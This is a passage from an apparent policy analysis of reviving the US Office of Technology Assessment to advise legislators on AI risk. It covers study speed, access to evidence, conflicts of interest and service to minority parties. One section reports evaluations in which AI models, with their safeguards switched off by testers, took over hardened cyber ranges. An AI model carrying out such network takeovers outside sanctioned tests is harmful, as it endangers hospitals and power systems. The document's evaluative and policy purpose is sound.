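| Tech CONNECT draft | A congressional science adviser | Finds the right expert quickly | Depends on what other bodies have chosen to study |

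The adviser's office would be the cheapest to set up, and it might be enough for a member who only needs to find out what GAO has already written. On catastrophic AI risk, it would mostly pass on the ways others have framed the problem.

### Speed

Progress in AI hacking during 2026 offers a test of whether an office like OTA could keep up. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. The institute's staff had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded against it. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute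 had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

OTA studies typically took 18 to 24 months. If Congress had approved one on AI hacking in April 2026, it would have appeared between October 2027 and April 2028. Its description of what models can do would have been out of date within eight months of the study's start.

Other parts of the study would have stayed current longer, because the network defenses of hospitals and power companies, liability after an attack, and the government's power to delay a release do not change with each new model. Delay mostly makes the measurements outdated, which suggests that an office should limit its long studies to these subjects and report test results separately as they come in. The German office published a study of generative AI about six months after the launch of ChatGPT,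 so a parliamentary body can work faster than OTA did if it accepts a narrower scope.

Two weeks is enough time to explain the December result to a senator and point out that nobody was defending the network. It is too short to repeat the test, convene a panel of people who disagree, or send a draft to outside reviewers, the steps that made OTA's reports credible. An analyst in a hurry will also tend to accept the member's question as asked and rely on the documents at hand, which on this subject often come from AI companies. Quick answers will be safest where researchers have already worked out, in a longer study, what the question should be.

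### Access to the evidence

A revived OTA would need a subpoena to get documents from an unwilling company. Its board would be evenly split between the two parties, so issuing a subpoena would require at least one vote from each party.

If OTA were revived under the 1972 Act, its right to information from federal agencies could matter more than its subpoena power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of a federal department, so the office could ask for the center's test results. Trade secret law and the center's agreements with companies might still prevent the office from publishing them, much as secrecy rules kept part of OTA's missile defence report from the public.

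An American office that relied on the center for its evidence about AI would also have a reason to soften any criticism of the center's tests. The German office had a similar reason to soften any criticism of the emergency authorities in its study of power cuts.

### Expertise and independence from industry

Congress cannot match what AI companies pay. The UK institute partly overcame this problem with its exemption from pay limits. H.R. 10946 relies instead on specialists who take leave from other jobs, which could bring in people with current knowledge of how companies train and test models.

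It also has two drawbacks. A specialist with a one-year term could not finish an OTA-length study, so permanent staff would have to complete work they might understand less well. An engineer on leave from an AI company also expects to go back to it, and so may have a conflict of interest. Critics already complain that the fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices have too many links to the industry. An office could reduce this problem by using people on leave to explain how the technology works, while keeping them away from the choice of questions and the final list of policy options. It could also publish their employers' names, much as a French report names the member of parliament responsible for it.

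People seldom disputed the technical skill of OTA's authors. Those who objected to its choice of Ashton Carter, for example, pointed to his links with a campaign group. Many AI experts have worked for an AI company, taken money from a safety charity or signed an open letter, so almost any author would face the same objection. The best answer found so far is to put people from several camps on the review panel, although this takes more than two weeks.

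An office paid by Congress would be more independent of AI companies than private evaluators, who need the companies' permission for access, or government institutes, which depend on the companies' cooperation to get models. But it would depend entirely on Congress, and companies could lobby Congress to cut its budget.

### Service to the minority party

The strongest argument for putting an adviser inside the legislature is that opposition parties have little access to advisers inside the executive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation answers to the Commerce Secretary and through him to the President. When one party controls both the White House and Congress, the other party cannot direct the center, chairs no committees and has no right to see unpublished test results. British opposition members are in a similar position, since they can question the minister but the minister chooses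 what to reveal.

An evenly divided board would give the minority party a say in choosing studies, but the majority could still block those that might embarrass it, since neither side could win a vote alone. The German rule that all parties must agree on the list of studies has the same limit. The minority would have gained most from the less formal help in the 2023 bill, which would have let any member ask for a briefing or for assistance with an amendment without the board's approval.

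### If institutes measure and a parliamentary office writes the options

These tests suggest dividing the work. Technical institutes would measure what AI models can do, since they have the equipment, staff and access. A parliamentary office would then turn their findings into policy options for members of every party.

For example, the UK institute's December result came from measuring whether two models could take over a hardened network. A parliamentary office would first ask what the finding implies for a real hospital, where somebody may be defending the network and the model's safeguards are on. It could then set out options, such as requiring companies to report a result like this before release, paying for better defences in public services, restricting who can use such models, or waiting for a test with active defenders. For each option, it would describe the cost, who would bear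 it and what would have to be true for the option to be worthwhile.

OTA worked in much this way in 1979, when it compared the executive agencies' estimates of nuclear casualties without a weapons laboratory of its own. The method works less well when one institute has run the only test, because a parliamentary office can question that institute's assumptions but cannot show what results different assumptions would have produced.

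In this arrangement, the people who decide what to measure would have most of the power to frame the risks. Ministers set an institute's remit. Companies influence which models the institute gets and when, and they supply some of the definitions. The UK institute concluded that its December result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking abilities, but OpenAI had defined "Critical". An office that started from this rating would base its policy options on a threshold that a company chose for its own purposes.

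Erik Millstone's proposal to state such assumptions in advance would be useful, provided that legislators helped set them. Each year, a committee could agree with the institute on which abilities and harms to test for, and the minority party could have the right to add some questions. The office could publish the questions the institute declined, along with the institute's reasons. Ministers, or the President in the United States, might resist this because it would let a legislature direct part of an executive agency's work.

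Without such an arrangement, an office's advice would have the same gaps as the measurements. British ministers announced that their institute would not focus on bias. A committee comparing the dangers of AI hacking and of unfair decisions about welfare or policing would therefore receive test results on hacking but have to look elsewhere for evidence on unfair decisions. The European network's reports of 2023 and 2024 had the opposite gap.
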